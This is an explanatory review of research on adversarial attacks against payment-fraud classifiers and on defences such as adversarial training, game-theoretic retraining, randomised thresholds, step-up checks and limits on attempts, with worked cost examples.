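A bank can check how well its classifier withstands attack by altering known fraudulent payments and scoring them again. The result depends heavily on which alterations the test allows. A gradient attack can change features that no thief controls, and it can produce records that a bank would reject before scoring them, such as a payment from a card that is 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard. A classifier can therefore fail badly on such payments and still be hard to fool in practice.

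### How FraudBench limits the attacker

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much the rules of a test change its result. They used IEEE-CIS, Sparkov, the European card set and loans from Lending Club. Their main attack, aimed at a small neural network, takes ten gradient steps and can move each column by up to 0.1 in total, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for a numeric column.

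They ran the attack under four sets of rules:

- The attack can produce any record at all.
- The attack runs without limits, and a filter then discards invalid records, such as those with a negative count.
- After every step, a repair makes the categories valid again by setting the largest value in each group to 1 and the rest to 0.
- The same repair runs, and the attack can change only the fields on a list of those a fraudster could plausibly control.

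The results below are for IEEE-CIS, the online card payments. A valid success is a payment that obeys all the rules and whose classification changed.

| Attack on the neural network | PR-AUC | Share of altered payments that are valid | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.433 | – | – |
| No limits | 0.075 | 0% | 0 |
| No limits, then filter | 0.433 | 100% | 0 |
| Repair after each step | 0.079 | 45% | 94 |
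| Repair and list of changeable fields | 0.412 | 100% | 4 |

The unlimited attack nearly destroyed the network's ranking, but none of its altered payments was valid, so the filter removed them all and the score returned to its original level. Zeng and colleagues warn that this does not show the network is safe, because an attack that ignores the rules may simply be bad at producing valid payments. The repaired attack supports their warning, as it produced 94 valid successes.

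Freezing the fields outside the fraudster's control cut the number of successful attacks to about 4 among roughly 11,800 test payments. PR-AUC fell from 0.433 to 0.412, a drop smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.033). Much of the useful information in IEEE-CIS seems to be in fields that the fraudster cannot edit.

The last row probably understates the danger, though, because by the published formulas a category can never change in the repaired versions. A Visa card starts as 1 for Visa and 0 for Mastercard, the attack can move these only to 0.9 and 0.1, and the repair turns them back into 1 and 0. A real thief, however, can use a card of another brand or give an e-mail address from another provider.

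In the benchmark's headline result, valid successes rose from about 4 with the filter to 2,832 with the repair and the list of changeable fields. This result comes from the loan data, where the task is to predict default. A loan's instalment has to match its amount, interest rate and term, so the attack recalculated the instalment after each step. Borrowers also supply some of the fields that the model relied on, such as their income. The result shows how misleading a filter can be, but it does not measure the risk to card payments. The total may also include good loans that the model was led to reject, which no applicant would want, because any changed classification counts as a success.

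Zeng and colleagues used only a random tenth of each dataset, split it at random instead of by date, and repeated each test with just three random seeds. They also limited the attack's changes in standard deviations rather than money. If order amounts had a standard deviation of €200, the attack could change an amount by at most €20, although a thief can easily buy something at half the price.

### Attack budgets in money

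*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) instead assigns a dollar cost to each change an attacker makes. On the IEEE-CIS dataset, the attacker can change the card type, e-mail domain and device type, and pays for each change. The profit from a successful attack is the value of the fraud minus the cost of the changes. At each step, the attack makes the change that lowers the fraud score most per dollar.

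The attack's average success rate across logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network designed for tables was 45% with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit. Switching categories alone, which FraudBench's repair prevents, therefore often evaded detection. The average profit against the neural network was about $125.

Those rates are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the attacker could look up the fraud score of any payment as often as necessary and did not lose a card when an attempt failed. Kireev and colleagues note that the profit calculation can include the expected loss from being caught, but their tests left it out.

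### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer alters some of the known frauds until the current model classifies them as legitimate, adds them to the training data with the label "fraud", and trains the model again. The developer repeats this with each updated model until performance under attack stops improving.

In FraudBench, a neural network trained this way had a PR-AUC of 0.453 on IEEE-CIS under the realistic limits, against 0.412 for the ordinary network. The gain of 0.041 is only a little larger than the variation between runs. Even under attack, the hardened network scored higher than the ordinary network did with no attack (0.433), so part of the gain may come from better training in general. Under the same limits, the training raised the score from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov and from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans. It did not raise the score on the European card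 set, where the test portion had only about ten frauds. Zeng and colleagues do not give the hardened network's scores on unaltered payments, so it is unknown whether the training weakens ordinary detection.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, measured that cost on real card-not-present payments. The team, mainly from the fraud-detection vendor Feedzai, used about 34 million online payments from a payment network, training on the first ten weeks, tuning on the next four and testing on the last six. This is the most realistic test of a defence on card data described here, because it carries each change through to the aggregated features. If a thief cuts a payment from €100 to €50, the card's total for the last hour also falls by €50. Changing the time of a payment changes which earlier payments fall inside each window. Recomputing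 every window would have been too slow, so the team trained models to estimate the new totals and dropped the features that the models estimated poorly.

Fraud experts helped to set a cost for each kind of change, on a scale where making every change to the maximum costs 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
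| New card number, same card details | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

Even random changes got past an ordinary boosted-tree model 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the attacker's budget. Success rose sharply once the budget allowed a new card, because a new card resets the velocity counts.

Melo and colleagues then hardened the model by altering 5% of the training frauds in each round. They scored models by average recall at false-positive rates up to 1%, since a bank cannot handle many more alerts than that. Moderate attacks cut the ordinary model's score by about 30%, and the strongest attacks made it no better than guessing. The hardened models largely avoided the loss from moderate attacks, but they scored 4% to 7% lower than the ordinary model on unaltered payments.

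Because this score is an average of recall, it can be used to calculate when hardening is worthwhile. If the hardened model lost nothing further under attack, it would outperform the original once attacks of this moderate strength made up between 13% and 23% of fraud. There is no public evidence that this much fraud is adapted to a bank's model. The simulated attackers also had advantages over real ones, since the random search made 500 attempts per payment and the more targeted searches could see the model's exact score. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker gets only a few tries before the bank blocks further attempts.

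A bank that wants to keep its old recall with a weaker model has to lower its threshold and flag more genuine payments. The artificial frauds that Paladini and colleagues added to bank-transfer data also led to more flags on genuine payments.

Other studies also find that adversarial training helps, though they are less relevant to card fraud. Kapdi (2026), in the master's project *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems*, tried ten attacks on five kinds of model trained on IEEE-CIS and reports that adversarial training significantly improved robustness. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, found the same for a neural network that predicts credit default.

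### Clipping values and combining models

Clipping is a defence that takes little compute and pulls extreme values back into the normal range before scoring. FraudBench moved values more than three standard deviations from the training average back to that limit. Clipping lowered the network's PR-AUC under the realistic attack from 0.412 to 0.367 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.326 on Sparkov, and did not change it on the loan data. The attack moved each number by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely pushed values past the limit. Clipping probably also removed real signs of fraud, such as unusually large amounts.

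The idea behind an ensemble is that an attack on one model may not work on the others. FraudBench's ensemble averages the scores of logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. Its PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS ranged from 0.030 to 0.516, depending on the test:

| Test on IEEE-CIS | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no limits | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| Square Attack, then filter | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
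| Comparison of defences, realistic limits | 0.412 | – | 0.030 |

Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it works on models without gradients. Only 3% to 22% of its altered payments were valid, so the filtered scores in the second row mostly reflect how many attacks failed the rules. The ranking of the models also reversed, with the neural network looking strongest without limits and XGBoost looking strongest after the filter.

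The 0.030 is hard to interpret because Zeng and colleagues do not specify which attack they used on the ensemble. The network's 0.412 in that row comes from the gradient attack, which cannot run directly on XGBoost. A random ranking would score about 0.035. On the European card set, the ensemble scored higher than the network, with 0.794 against 0.598 in the comparison of defences and 0.728 against 0.651 under Square Attack. However, XGBoost alone scored 0.774 under Square Attack. These results do not justify adopting an ensemble as a defence. Zeng and colleagues also did not test XGBoost, the model most like those that many payment companies use, with attacks that obey the realistic limits.

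### Training against the fraudster's best reply

Adversarial training treats the attack as a fixed procedure. A game-theoretic defence goes further and assumes that a fraudster will choose whichever disguise pays best against the current classifier. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, set out the original version. The attacker finds the cheapest change that gets a fraud accepted, and makes it only if it costs less than the fraud is worth. The defender works out these changes in advance and corrects the probability of seeing each kind of record:

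P(x′ | fraud, after disguise) = Σ P(x | fraud)

The sum covers every x that the fraudster would turn into x′, including x′ itself if the fraudster would leave it alone.

Suppose that each month a merchant receives 1,000 genuine and 2 fraudulent €90 orders of one type, a fraud risk of 0.2%, and blocks 30 fraudulent €420 orders. If all 30 thieves would switch to the €90 order, the merchant should expect 32 frauds among 1,032 such orders, or 3.1%. With the costs from the headphones example, it should challenge a €90 order when the risk exceeds 2.4%, so it would challenge all of them. If the thieves do not switch, it inconveniences 1,000 honest customers a month to catch two frauds.

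Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on spam. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam e-mails, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each message. A filter designed to counter this missed 93 and blocked no genuine messages. Its success depended on exact knowledge of what the spammer could do and at what cost.

When spammers and the filter both kept adapting, the filter's performance swung between two levels. Innocent words became suspicious once spammers used them, so spammers dropped them, and the words began to look innocent again. Something similar may happen in payments, since Tax and colleagues note that fraudsters sometimes retry old methods to check whether a system still catches them.

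In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) made the approach work with almost any classifier. Their method finds the attacker's best modification of each malicious example, adds it to the training data and retrains. It stops when the data already contain all of these modified examples, usually after 5 to 20 rounds. The error minimised in training is then an upper bound on the classifier's error on the attacked training examples. This guarantee depends on modelling the attacker correctly. They tested the method on spam and handwritten digits, not fraud.

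A bank never knows a thief's exact costs. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) consider it unrealistic in security work to assume that each side knows the other's costs. They simulate many attackers with different costs and gains, and count how often each disguise is the best choice. If 40% of the simulated thieves switched to the €90 order, the merchant would expect 14 frauds among 1,014 orders, a risk of 1.4%, and would take no action against those customers.

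In a University of Virginia project, Zeager and colleagues tried the game-theoretic approach on card payments, using a logistic regression detector and a real dataset, according to the UVA School of Data Science. They found the strategy that let the most fraud through, assumed that fraudsters would use it next, and improved the detector to counter it. Mead, Lewris and colleagues (2018) report in *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* that the retrained detectors did better than fixed ones. But the future fraudsters were simulated, so the project does not show that real ones would behave that way.

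### Making the classifier less predictable

A thief who learns by trial and error needs the classifier to stay the same long enough to learn from it. Mead and colleagues tested whether changing the classifier's threshold would slow the learning. Their simulated thief pays $50 for each stolen card and chooses between $5 and $50 purchases. The card stops working after a decline or five purchases. The classifier was a logistic regression trained on real card data from a large financial institution.

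The thief soon learned the best strategy when the threshold was fixed. As the threshold changed more often, from every 64 cards to every 32 and then every 16, the thief captured less of the available money. Changing it more often than that brought little further benefit.

The detector had only three inputs and a ROC-AUC of 0.64, so a real system might behave differently. Mead and colleagues also did not count the honest customers affected. If a bank has already chosen the threshold that best balances its costs, moving it means more false declines or more missed fraud.

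Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, prove that in their version of the game the best defence is partly random. For a single type of attacker, the bank should flag a payment with probability

π = max{ 0, (U − G) / (U + D) }

Here U is what the thief gains if the payment goes through, D is what the thief loses if it does not, and G is the average gain per attempt that the bank will tolerate. If a declined attempt costs the thief a €20 card and G is also €20, the bank should flag 80% of €180 payments, 50% of €60 payments, and none of €20 or less. Any payment of €20 or more then earns the thief €20 on average, so the thief has no reason to prefer one of these amounts over another.

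However, the bank would also flag half of the genuine €60 payments with the same features. Roussillon and Loiseau include the cost of false alarms when choosing G, and because fraud is so rare in card payments, G would have to be much higher for common kinds of purchase. They also consider a bank that is unsure which type of attacker it faces, and illustrate the method with a simulated fraud game based on a public card dataset.

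### Features the fraudster cannot set

The simplest way to stop a thief from manipulating a feature is to remove it from the model. Kireev and colleagues removed the card type, e-mail domain and device type from IEEE-CIS. Accuracy fell from 0.755 to 0.685 on a test where guessing would score 0.5, so the model made about 29% more mistakes, a large loss for protecting only three fields. Removing manipulable features from a dataset of Twitter bots barely reduced accuracy, so the loss depends on how much a model relies on the removed fields.

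A defence is not worth using if it lowers accuracy by more than removing features does, as adversarial training against a $30 budget did on IEEE-CIS. Kireev and colleagues got better results by matching the protection to the value of each payment. A thief who wants to keep at least $10 can spend up to $10 disguising a $20 fraud and $1,990 disguising a $2,000 one, so training should concentrate on large payments.

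Many features fall between the two extremes. A thief can choose a device but cannot easily use one that the customer has used for two years, so "known device" is much harder to fake than "type of device". But the "known device" feature also counts against an honest customer with a new phone.

Fraudsters can also exploit corrections meant to protect honest customers. Tax and colleagues warn that if a system adjusts its decisions to treat people in a certain country fairly, a fraudster may use a VPN to appear to be there.

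### Extra checks and limits on attempts

Step-up authentication helps because fooling the classifier does not help a thief pass the check. Consider again the bank with 500 alerts, 100 of them fraudulent, on payments of €180 each. The costs are those of the headphones example:

| Response to the 500 alerts | Fraud prevented | Cost of inconveniencing 400 genuine customers | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
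| Decline | €18,000 | €8,000 | €10,000 |
| Challenge, one fraudster in ten passes | €16,200 | €800 | €15,400 |
| Challenge, half of fraudsters pass | €9,000 | €800 | €8,200 |

Checking a payment with a one-time code is better than declining it, as long as thieves are not good at stealing the codes. A thief who cannot pass the check must also get the headphones order's score below 1.2%, rather than below 50%. The check does not help with payments that already score below 1.2%, or with scams.

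Limits on repeated attempts make it harder for a thief to learn which transactions the model accepts. Most of the successful attacks in the laboratory needed hundreds of tries. If a merchant allows three failed attempts per device each day, a thief who needs 300 failures to learn a pattern must use 100 devices to finish in one day, or wait longer. Assuming, for illustration, that each fake device costs €2, the extra €200 would not deter someone expecting several €180 orders. The delay may matter more, because it gives investigators time to find the attack and retrain the model.

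Honest customers also mistype security codes or try a second card when the first does not work. Limits on attempts per card should therefore allow for a few mistakes, and limits on shared devices and internet addresses have to be looser still.

### What a decline reveals

A thief who saw a decline message such as "amount too high for this merchant" would know what to change. A merchant can instead show the same general message for every decline and keep the fraud score secret. FraudBench's results suggest, as a rough guide, that hiding the scores alone makes little difference to an attacker who can keep trying. HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's decisions, cut XGBoost's PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS to 0.060 in two runs. Square Attack, which also uses the scores, cut it to 0.037 without limits. Mead and colleagues' simulated thief also learned from approvals and declines alone.

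Keeping the reason for a decline secret is therefore most useful together with limits on attempts. It also leaves honest customers unsure whether to correct the expiry date, use another card or call the bank. The issuer can reduce this problem by explaining the decline to the cardholder in its own app, which a thief with only the card number cannot access.

### Approving some risky payments on purpose

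A merchant can approve a small share of payments regardless of their score, as a control group, to learn whether payments it would otherwise have blocked were fraudulent. Tax and colleagues say the cost is high because the merchant knowingly lets some fraud through.

In the earlier example, the merchant blocked 900 orders, 295 of them fraudulent. Approving a random one in 50 lets through 18 orders, about six of them fraudulent. At €180 each, the fraud costs about €1,060, while accepting the 12 genuine orders recovers about €240. For a net cost of about €820, the merchant learns that roughly a third of the blocked orders are fraudulent, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. About six cardholders also have to dispute a charge that the merchant could have prevented.

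Tax and colleagues suggest choosing a sample that favours payments where a mistake would be cheap or the model is unsure. A merchant might approve one in ten risky €20 orders and one in 200 risky €500 orders, then count each approved order 10 or 200 times in training so that the sample still represents all the blocked orders. However, large weights make the estimate less stable and magnify labelling errors. If nobody disputes a fraud in the one-in-200 group, the classifier treats it as 200 genuine payments. The merchant should therefore check these few orders with the cardholder's bank instead of waiting for a chargeback.
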